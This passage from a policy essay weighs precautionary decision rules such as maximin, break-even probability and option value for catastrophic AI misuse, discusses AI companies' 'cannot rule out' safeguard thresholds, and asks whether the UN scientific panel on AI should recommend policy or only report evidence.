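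Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should follow maximin when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face other options that could end in a result they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The field seems to agree on this last point. The philosopher Hopster writes that all scholars who work on the precautionary principle require a realistic possibility of harm.

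Catastrophic misuse meets these conditions unevenly:

- **No reliable probabilities.** This is partly true. Nobody can defend a precise figure for a biological attack, but the imaginary panel does have bounds, 0.1% and 10%. In *We simply do not know*, Sunstein argues that complete ignorance of the odds is rare in regulation and that officials can usually name a range.
- **An unacceptable outcome.** A million deaths qualifies on any reasonable view. Financial losses of $100 billion, which Saeri and colleagues also counted as a catastrophe, are less clear, because a rich country could recover from them.
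- **A realistic threat.** AI agents have already broken into a real company, so cyber misuse passes easily. For biology, the experiments support some steps, such as planning, and not others. That is enough to call the route realistic but not enough to call it likely.
- **Little to lose.** This depends entirely on the measure. Few people would miss a chatbot's advice on growing a dangerous virus, but halting all progress in AI would mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of income.

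The last condition matters most. It implies that "should we take precautions against AI misuse?" has no single answer, because under maximin the same hazard can justify a filter but not a moratorium.

The condition that people lose almost nothing by taking precautions also exposes Gardiner's rule to the charge that it is trivial, since people don't need philosophy to tell them to avoid a catastrophe when they have so little to lose. Sunstein takes this charge seriously because the disputed cases are the ones where precaution would bring large losses. He doubts that Gardiner's own example of climate change meets the condition, because rapid cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and increase poverty. He adds that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, once offered by defenders of maximin as model cases, now look badly out of date. Panels should take that as a warning, because the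 people who chose those examples also thought the catastrophes were realistic.

Sunstein proposes comparing how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's with how much people would give up to avoid it. Officials can often estimate both roughly without any probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology would at best bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million. The maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, would require a ban, and that would be absurd. If the worst case were a million deaths and the best case a slightly better search engine, the ban would look sensible. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where unknown odds of real catastrophe make it imprudent to wait and learn.

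Budgets also limit precaution. Sunstein points out that a country that spent whatever it took to remove every potential catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that are merely very bad but 90% certain to occur. A government therefore has to ask whether the money it would spend on preventing AI misuse would save more people if it went to ordinary hospitals or to defences against natural pandemics.

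The legal scholar Matthew Tokson is more confident that maximin applies. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. He was responding to *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical newsletter, which argues that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this standard would invalidate a large part of existing law. That reply is strong, but his evidence for the size of the risk is weaker. He relies on a majority of AI experts giving extinction or something like it at least a 10% chance, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, only some wordings of the question produced such a majority. He also concedes that the lost benefits of AI could outweigh its harms, and a government that weighs those benefits is no longer following maximin.

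#### Steel's test for precautions that backfire

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein's objection differently, by treating the precautionary principle as a family of rules with three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. All of these rules must meet the requirement that scientific uncertainty not paralyse decisions about serious threats. Steel adds two limits, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the rule that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

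The precautionary rule "if there is a plausible way for an activity to kill a million people, stop it" would prohibit a model that coaches novices in virology. But it would also prohibit a ban on AI in biology, because the ban could plausibly kill a million people by delaying a vaccine in the next natural pandemic. The ban therefore fails Steel's consistency test under this version of the rule. A filter that refuses detailed help with a few dangerous viruses, with exemptions for known laboratories, passes much more easily because it is hard to find a plausible way for the filter to cause a million deaths.

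An advocate of the ban could demand stronger evidence and count only harms with experimental support. But then the evidence against the model would have to meet the same standard, and the novice trial might not be enough. This symmetry is the best feature of Steel's account. Its weakness is that someone still has to choose how much evidence the rule requires, and the sceptics and the worried members would choose differently. *There is no core to precaution* makes a more radical objection to Gardiner, denying that any one decision rule captures what sensible caution involves.

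### The break-even probability

A panel that has at least rough probabilities can ask a more practical question: how likely must a catastrophe be before a particular measure pays for itself? Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the measure, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The measure is worthwhile if

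C + (1 − r)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > C ÷ (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*. In the previous section's example, p* was 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%.

In a dollar version of the example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a measure would remove 30% of the risk. If the measure costs $6 billion, p* is 6 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000), which is again 2%. If it costs $150 million, p* is 0.05%. The table gives the expected gain or loss from each measure.

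| Probability of catastrophe | Measure costing $6 billion | Measure costing $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | −$5.7 billion | +$0.15 billion |
| 1.04% (geometric mean) | −$2.9 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| 5.05% (average) | +$9.2 billion | +$15.0 billion |
| 10% (worried members) | +$24.0 billion | +$29.9 billion |

As before, the expensive measure is worth its price if the panel uses the average of its members' estimates, but not if it uses the geometric mean. The cheap measure is worth its price on every member's estimate, so the panel can support it without pooling the estimates. For a measure that removes 30% of the risk, the sceptics' estimate justifies spending up to $300 million, and the worried members' estimate justifies up to $30 billion. The dispute about probability affects the decision only if the price is between those two figures.

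Governments already use this kind of reasoning when they cannot assign probabilities within a range. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Break-even analysis cannot show whether to act when the cost falls within the range of benefits, as it does for the $6 billion measure.

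#### What the formula leaves out

A low cost doesn't justify a measure on its own, because a cheap measure may also do very little. The sceptics support the $150 million measure only if it removes at least 15% of the risk. Nobody has good figures for this share, r, only forecasters' opinions. Members of a divided panel may disagree about r as much as about p.

The size of the danger and the effect of a measure can also be linked. Suppose the worried members are concerned mainly because attackers can download open models, and the measure affects only commercial ones. Then the measure would remove perhaps 10% of the risk if they are right and 30% if the sceptics are right. The expected benefit falls to $5.15 billion, less than the $6 billion cost, even though the average probability is still 5.05%. A panel that estimates the danger and the measure's effect separately, then multiplies the averages,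 will overstate the benefit.

The cost C has to include the benefits people give up. A screening office with a budget of $150 million costs far more if it also delays a useful drug by a year. Sunstein reverses his cybersecurity case to argue that a ban would be a mistake if a technology would do $500 million of harm but bring benefits of at least $600 million and perhaps $500 billion. In such a case, uncertainty about the size of the benefits counts in favour of the technology, just as uncertainty about the harm counts in favour of precaution.

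A measure can also cause a catastrophe, and this changes the arithmetic more than one might expect. If it adds a probability d of an equally large disaster, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C ÷ L + d) ÷ r.

With d at one in a thousand, p* rises only from 2% to 2.3% for the $6 billion measure, but from 0.05% to 0.38% for the $150 million measure. Because 0.38% is above the sceptics' estimate, the panel is no longer unanimous. Opponents of a cheap measure should therefore focus less on its price and more on showing that it could backfire.

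Precaution could backfire by concentrating power. Rules that restrict who may build or use the most capable models leave those models with a few companies and governments, which could misuse them. Saeri and colleagues counted the worldwide collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, so d should include this danger. Its size is as contested as that of the original risk, and it varies between measures. A licence that only three companies can obtain excludes almost everyone, whereas a duty to test models mainly excludes companies that can't afford the tests.

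The example's $1 trillion for L would be far too low for a catastrophe that killed a million people if each death counts as $10 million, which is close to the figure US regulators use. L would then be at least $10 trillion, and p* for the expensive measure would drop to 0.2%, still above the sceptics' estimate. A panel's answer can therefore depend on a dollar value for human life that no member was appointed to set. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more to avoid the first, because a country can absorb a $10 billion loss without much disruption.

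#### Tiny probabilities

As L grows, p* shrinks towards zero. If the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, and each life is still valued at $10 million, the $6 billion measure breaks even at about one chance in four million. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would justify any finite cost. Amodio describes how risk analysts ran into these "zero-infinity" problems and argues that value-laden political decisions then replace the calculation. Critics of precaution regard this as proof that the approach can justify anything.

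Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat is meant to keep people from having to take every imaginable catastrophe seriously. A definition that a UNESCO ethics commission adopted in 2005, quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, serves the same purpose by covering only harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Symmetry is another argument for such a limit. If people may imagine a one-in-four-million chance that an AI model leads to extinction, they may also imagine one that restricting the model does, for example because a country without it fails to stop a plague. Nobody can say which story is more likely when the chances are that small, so neither should count.

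No formula determines where "plausible" begins, but the imaginary panel's estimates are far above the range where that is a problem. Its sceptics put the probability at one in a thousand, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The objection applies to arguments that defend a measure by multiplying a very small probability by a very large harm. A panel can avoid it by asking for a mechanism and some evidence for each step before it accepts any figure.

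### The value of waiting to learn

The break-even formula assumes that the government has only one chance to decide, but often it can decide later with better information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France showed independently that being able to wait changes the answer when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it cannot undo the development. Preserving the area therefore has an extra benefit, the option value, which an ordinary comparison of expected gains omits.

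Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, is irreversible, like developing wilderness, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would bring $10 billion of benefits if it is harmless but do $100 billion of damage if it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100), or $4.5 billion, which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Waiting for the results and releasing the model only if it is harmless is worth 0.95 × 9, or about $8.6 billion.

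Waiting a year helps only if someone runs the test in that time. Otherwise, the developer faces the same choice with $1 billion less to gain. The more confident people already are, the less they can learn from a test. With these figures, waiting is not worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 1%.

Regulation can be irreversible too, as sceptics of precaution rightly stress. Companies abandon research that the rules make unprofitable, and skilled teams break up. Firms that have paid to comply may lobby to keep the rules because the cost keeps competitors out. Repealing a law also takes political effort that legislators may prefer to use elsewhere. When regulation would be hard to reverse, the argument from option value supports delaying it. Sunstein quotes US guidance, in force until 2023, that allowed regulators to defer a decision until they had more data but warned that delay has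 drawbacks as well.

The panel's expensive measure involves a trade-off between the two kinds of irreversibility. This example assumes that the $1 trillion risk is spread evenly over five years, that the two camps are equally likely to be right, and that new evidence will show which one is. Each half-year of delay then loses a tenth of the measure's benefit.

| Decision | If the worried members are right | If the sceptics are right | Average |
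|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no refund | +$24.0 billion | −$5.7 billion | +$9.2 billion |
| Wait six months for the evidence | +$21.0 billion | 0 | +$10.5 billion |
| Wait a year for the evidence | +$18.0 billion | 0 | +$9.0 billion |
| Adopt now, cancel after six months if the sceptics are right, and save 90% of the cost | +$24.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$11.7 billion |

If the evidence takes six months, waiting is better than imposing an irreversible measure. If it takes a year, imposing the measure immediately is slightly better. A measure that the government can cancel is better than either option, so people who are unsure about the danger have reason to care about how a rule ends as well as how strict it is. Real evidence will be less decisive than in this example, which reduces the value of both waiting and being able to cancel. If a catastrophe happened in the first six months,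 those who had recommended waiting would see the comparison very differently, but that would not show that they had reasoned badly.

### The "cannot rule out" rule in practice

The leading AI companies have adopted a form of precaution for their own models. Each defines a dangerous level of capability in advance. When its tests can no longer show that a new model is below that level, the company applies stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

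Anthropic used this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was the threshold for the next level of protection. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic activated the protections because it "could not rule out" the need for them. It also explains that these tests take longer as a model approaches the threshold, so a company that insisted on an answer before acting would face the longest delay when the danger was greatest.

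The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models monitored conversations and blocked a small class of harmful answers, at first only about biological weapons, and vetted users could apply for exemptions. More than 100 security controls protected the weights against theft. According to Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the filters may sometimes block legitimate questions, and the company may remove or adjust the safeguards if it concludes that the model is below the threshold. Under the European Commission's conditions, the safeguards were proportionate and subject to review.

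Anthropic also acted on more than a bare possibility. It applied the rule because results had changed, and it ruled out the need for the still stricter level above. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, did not come close to the threshold. "Cannot rule out" therefore required some positive evidence, as Gardiner's realistic threat does. OpenAI took a similar path in June 2025, when its models were approaching its own "High" threshold for biology and it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

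#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6 Astra much faster, and it concerned a more dangerous level. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its tests, and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acts on its own.

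The doubt was gone by 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. In expert-led assessments, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. It had done something similar to an operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September.

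If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. Later events justified the early safeguards, but one success does not validate the rule, because the same company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Anthropic had no such confirmation when it acted on Claude Opus 4, and a rule of this kind is bound to produce some false alarms. As with the break-even question, these are acceptable if the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent.

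Astra's safeguards had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also leaves most defenders without the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems and lets a company decide who gets it. In tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch the rest.

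A deeper problem is that the rule depends on tests that can still rule out danger. When every strong model scores above expert level on the old tests, a company can rule out very little, and the rule applies the stronger safeguards to every strong model. That may be the right policy, but the choice of safeguards then no longer depends on test results. A company that pays for the safeguards also has a motive to conclude that it can rule out the danger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states how low the probability of a danger must be before it counts as ruled out.

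A divided panel could easily agree that it cannot rule out a catastrophe, even if its sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and its worried members put it at 10%. That agreement may be enough for a government to justify a measure that costs $150 million and removes 30% of the risk. It doesn't help the government decide on the $6 billion measure, because that measure's break-even probability lies between the two estimates.

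## Should an expert body recommend precaution, or only report the evidence?

A panel that agrees it cannot rule out a catastrophe could report only that, or it could also tell governments what to do about it. The UN's scientific panel on AI only reports the evidence. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, defended that choice when they presented the panel's preliminary report to journalists on 1 July 2026. The UN's machine-made transcript of the briefing has some garbled names, but the argument is clear enough.

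### The case for separation

Bengio bases his argument on a distinction between facts and preferences. How many people could make a virus with an AI model's help is a question of fact, but how much delay to medical research a country should accept to stop them depends on what its people want. He said that when the two mix, "the truth gets distorted".

He also gave the practical reason that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder for the panel to supply evidence. A government that dislikes a proposed rule has a motive to attack the findings behind it, but it can accept findings that come without recommendations and keep its policy. Ressa similarly said that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it prescribes nothing.

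Separating evidence from recommendations works only if someone else is able to make the recommendations. Under this plan, member states do that at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first session lasted two days, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ describes the Dialogue as a place to share practices and build common understanding, with no power to regulate or enforce. Governments can also act on the report at home, but the panel found that most of them lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

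Several journalists were not satisfied with the panel's decision to make no recommendations. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, when the US government had just withdrawn and then restored two of Anthropic's models. Bengio repeated that recommendations were not the panel's role. A reporter from the news agency AFP said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also confined itself to explaining the science thirty years ago. She said this hadn't worked, and many of the IPCC's experts later began telling governments what to do.

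### What the climate panel's history supports

The AFP reporter's account does not distinguish the IPCC from its members. The IPCC still makes no recommendations, and scientists who campaign on climate do so as individuals. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate treaty that governments signed two years later. Emissions kept rising, but governments had plenty of recommendations from other sources, and cutting emissions was expensive. One more recommendation would probably not have changed that.

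Bengio drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He said that people who had witnessed the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. But the IPCC already made no recommendations when that wrangling took place. Governments argue over the summary because they have to approve it line by line. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this requirement the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The UN panel is safer from political editing mainly because governments have no vote on its text, and it would keep that protection even if it made recommendations. Governments could still retaliate, for example by cutting its funding or appointing more agreeable members when the present terms end.

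The recommendation at the briefing came from Secretary-General António Guterres, not the panel. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, he said his message to governments was "do not wait", then left the co-chairs to present their findings, citing the panel's independence. This is how separation is supposed to work, with scientists describing the evidence and a political official drawing the practical conclusion. However, he did not say which measures to take or what drawbacks he thought worth accepting, and he addressed only one half of the evidence dilemma, the danger of acting too late. Many people watching will have taken his advice to be the scientists' own.

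### How much evidence is enough?

The co-chairs' position resembles what philosophers call the value-free ideal. On this view, moral and political values may guide which questions scientists study, but should not affect what they conclude from the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot meet this ideal. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

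Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and the harm each error would do.

Suppose a panel has to decide whether to write "AI gives novices meaningful uplift". Let p be the probability that the sentence is true, A the harm from asserting it wrongly (a false alarm, which might lead to needless restrictions on research), and M the harm from wrongly leaving it out (a missed hazard). Asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM. The panel should therefore assert the sentence only if

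p > A ÷ (A + M).

If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel needs the probability of the hazard to be above 50% to recommend precaution. If a missed hazard is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. A panel that insists on 95% is implicitly treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed hazard.

Calling an improvement "meaningful" also requires choosing how large it must be. The probabilities below are approximations based on the trial of 153 novices, in which the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They are calculated from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a probability of any improvement close to the 85.5% that the researchers published.

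| Least improvement that counts as "meaningful" | Approximate probability | Errors equally bad (needs 50%) | Missed hazard nine times as bad (needs 10%) | False alarm 19 times as bad (needs 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 85% | Assert | Assert | Leave out |
| 1.2 times | 68% | Assert | Assert | Leave out |
| 1.5 times | 41% | Leave out | Assert | Leave out |
| 2 times | 13% | Leave out | Assert | Leave out |

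So the same trial can justify including the sentence or omitting it, and further analysis of the data can't show which column to use. Two members who agree on every number in the table could vote differently because one is more worried about a pandemic and the other about losing a vaccine.

Both co-chairs took positions on this at the briefing, although neither described it as a value judgement. Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence. Requiring more evidence for contested findings makes false alarms rarer and missed hazards more common, regardless of the harm at stake, and it lets anyone who can stir up controversy raise the standard of proof. Bengio leaned towards accepting weaker evidence. When a reporter asked why the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund seemed so calm about AI, he replied that waiting for strong evidence had earned them a good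 reputation but might not suit the speed at which AI is developing. This is Rudner's argument, since it makes how much evidence to demand depend on the harm that delay would do.

#### Choices before the final sentence

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, showed that scientists face the same problem long before they write a conclusion. Her main example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and differed on how many animals had tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts every doubtful case as a tumour will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms than one who counts only clear cases.

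The novice trial involved similar choices. If the researchers had made growing cells the main outcome, instead of completing all three core tasks, AI would have looked more helpful in the headline result. They had good scientific reasons for requiring all three tasks, because an attacker needs to complete them all. But that choice made the trial more likely to miss a moderate effect.

Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but should not replace evidence. On her view, a panel member who distrusts AI companies can demand more proof of safety, but should not treat her distrust as a reason to think that a model helps terrorists.

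### Can experts leave the weighing to others?

The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A panel that followed his advice would drop the sentence about meaningful uplift and publish the second column of the table. This approach suits a body with many readers, because the consequences of a mistake differ from one reader to another. The panel cannot choose one threshold that is right for both a health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccines and a university deciding whether to give its students a chatbot.

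Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 85% is still accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. The figure depends on the researchers' statistical model, and other reasonable models would give different figures. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that the remaining choices matter less, and that researchers can publish the result under several models to show the difference. But this answer works better for one trial than for the overall risk of an attack. A divided panel has no single probability to report until it picks a pooling formula, and the choice of formula alone can change the result fivefold.

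In 2013 the German philosopher of science Gregor Betz proposed a different defence, that scientists who advise governments can hedge a claim until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. Such a claim is as certain as the everyday facts people take for granted, so nobody has to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. Betz might rewrite the disputed sentence in a form that both sceptical and worried members could sign: "In one trial, novices using mid-2025 models did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices using only the internet, but the trial could not exclude a doubling of their success rate."

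Hedging can make a statement less useful. In the executive summary of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that advanced technical abilities "may allow novice private actors to use AI in malicious ways", and listed biotechnology beside fraud and disinformation. The statement is nearly impossible to dispute, but "may" could mean a chance of one in two or one in a million. It also obscures the difference between fraud, which criminals already commit with AI, and biological attacks, which they so far do not. Betz's method requires a hedged statement to be true, and a panel should also make it as informative as the evidence allows. The rewritten sentence about the trial is much more useful than "may allow" and no less certain.

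A panel's choice of which hedged statements to print can also influence readers. "Restrictions on AI may delay a vaccine" is as well supported as the panel's sentence about novices, and a summary that included only one of them would push readers towards a policy even if none of its claims were false or overconfident. Emphasis can have a similar effect. At the launch, according to UN News, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but science cannot guarantee it for most powerful technologies, and stressing the missing guarantee suggests that developers should have to prove safety.

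Jeffrey and Betz show that a panel can leave most of the value judgments to its readers, so it is worth trying to separate those judgments from the evidence. Rudner and Douglas are right that the panel must still make some of them, and it should state the ones that affected its findings. But their argument does not show that the panel should recommend policy. Deciding how sure to be before asserting a fact requires a rough sense of which mistake is worse. To recommend a ban, a panel would also have to judge what people would lose under it, who should bear those losses and how much people would give up to avoid the danger. Expertise in virology or computer science gives no special authority on those questions.

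### Widening the choice

Besides reporting evidence or recommending a measure, an expert body can describe several possible measures without choosing between them. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes between an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the options to one, and an honest broker, who sets out a range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. An advocate would have answered the Al Jazeera reporter's question by calling for an international body to test models before release. A broker would have presented that option alongside national testing institutes, company tests checked by outsiders, and no new rules, with the evidence on each.

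Pielke thinks that groups with diverse views are better than individuals at setting out policy options, so the role suits a divided panel. Members who disagree about the best option can often agree on which options to list. Ressa described something similar when she told journalists that the panel provides the evidence and the options. The panel must still judge what to include, because options that nobody would adopt waste readers' time, and an option it leaves out may never reach a minister. Always including "no new measures" is a simple way to avoid a list made up only of restrictions.

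Pielke warns mainly about stealth advocacy, in which experts push a policy while claiming only to report the science. Ressa came close to this at the same briefing when she said that, according to the report, the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating individual pieces of online content to regulating the systems that spread them. Calling a shift the most urgent ranks one goal above others, and no experiment can establish that ranking. An open recommendation would have been easier to challenge, because readers would have known they could reject it and still accept the findings.

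### Legitimacy

Even if a panel has good reasons for a recommendation, governments may not accept that it has the authority to make one. Oweke says that a scientific body needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. It has credibility if its methods are sound and nobody can suppress unwelcome results, and legitimacy if governments think that it takes account of their priorities and circumstances. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, and complete isolation from governments damages its legitimacy. Recommendations need more political legitimacy than findings do, because other scientists can check a finding against the studies but cannot check in the same way whether a patient should wait longer for a drug so that a virus is harder to make.

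The UN panel has broad support, but not from the United States, the country that matters most for access to advanced models. *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (Desmarais) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The Assembly had already approved the panel itself by consensus in August 2025. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

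A mandate that bars the panel from prescribing policy evidently did not protect it from the charge of dictating. Much the same happened to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also makes no recommendations. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, although it had backed the 2025 report. The reason is unclear. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks before, so the refusal may have had little to do with the report's contents. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

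These two cases weaken Bengio's practical argument but do not refute it. The panel did not win over the US government by staying silent on policy, but it might have lost the support of other governments if it had made recommendations, and nobody can observe what would have happened. China, for example, might have stopped supporting the panel if it had called for international inspections of AI developers.

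#### Members' interests

Companies that build AI could gain from weak rules, or from strict rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Researchers who study AI catastrophes may find funding more easily when people worry about such catastrophes. These interests don't prove that any member's judgement is biased, but readers need to know about them, particularly if the panel makes a recommendation.

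Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report. The report lists the panel's donors, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Other bodies have stricter arrangements. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its members' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want published declarations and a committee that can require a member to step aside from a topic. They also want pooled funding, so that no single government pays for a particular report. They disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the earlier UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

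*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have excluded anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allowed up to three industry-linked experts in each working group. People who know the models could then contribute to the research but not to the final text. This compromise is sensible for an assessment, and there is even more reason for it when a panel recommends rules that would affect its members' employers.

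The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but without published declarations of interest, the panel can do little to reassure readers who suspect that someone did.

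#### Chairs who campaign

Bengio told the briefing that he and Ressa are both active in policy debates outside the panel because they believe, as many climate scientists do, that scientists' voices matter. He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. Ressa said she was answering one question partly in a personal capacity. It is hard for an audience to tell members' personal views from the panel's. UN News quoted Ressa as co-chair when she called the risks to societies and the human species already "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

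Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* mentions Bengio's advocacy on existential risk and objects even to the panel's definition of AI, in which systems "learn from experience". The writer thinks this wording makes machines sound like people and steers policy. Tucker and colleagues note that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe matches the research agendas of some prominent members, though they do not doubt the members' integrity. Unless the panel explains how it chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether the evidence or the membership determined the emphasis.

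Experts keep their rights as citizens when they join a panel, and readers can allow for a known bias more easily than a hidden one. A ban on campaigning would also discourage people who know the subject well from joining. Campaigning is a greater problem when a chair does it, and greatest when that chair has final say over the text, as Bengio does under the Safety Report's published rules. Because he has had a leading role in both international assessments, agreement between them is also weaker confirmation than if different people had led them. Panels could ask chairs not to campaign for or against specific measures the panel is assessing. Members worried about AI risk can test whether this seems reasonable by imagining a chair who campaigned against AI regulation in her free time.

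### How others use a panel's silence

A panel that declines to recommend anything still influences policy, because other people draw conclusions from what it leaves out. An October 2026 Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argued that warnings about human extinction are "far from an expert consensus". It cited three assessments as evidence, including the International AI Safety Report, and presented the lack of consensus as a reason for calm.

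The premise is true, but it gives little support to the conclusion. The Safety Report's rules require its writers to say where experts disagree, so readers should expect a lack of consensus on any disputed question, whether the probability is 10% or one in a million. On the imaginary panel, where half the members say 0.1% and half say 10%, there is no consensus that a catastrophe is likely, and none that its probability is below 1%. A writer could make the panel seem calm by mentioning only the first fact, or alarmed by mentioning only the second. The editorial also concentrates on extinction, but an attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe under the definition Saeri and colleagues used, without threatening human extinction.

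Bloomberg's editors called on the US Congress to make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, to clarify who is liable for harm, and to pay for more testing of high-risk models. They evidently thought such measures did not need a consensus on extinction risk, which undercuts the argument that the lack of consensus is a reason to reject them.

Tucker and colleagues worry about the opposite effect. They argue that the UN panel presented existing rules as unfit for the most advanced models and gave too little attention to laws already in force, which could push governments towards hasty, discretionary action. They cite the US order of June 2026, issued without any statutory process, that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the panel's preliminary report, so the report cannot have caused it. But the worry is reasonable,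 because a government may improvise if it reads that its present tools don't work and finds no discussion of better ones.

A panel can prevent both misreadings without recommending a policy. When it reports that experts disagree, it can add that disagreement is not evidence of either a low or a high probability. When it finds that an existing rule falls short, it can say which part fails and whether anyone has tested an alternative.

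### When a recommendation is proper

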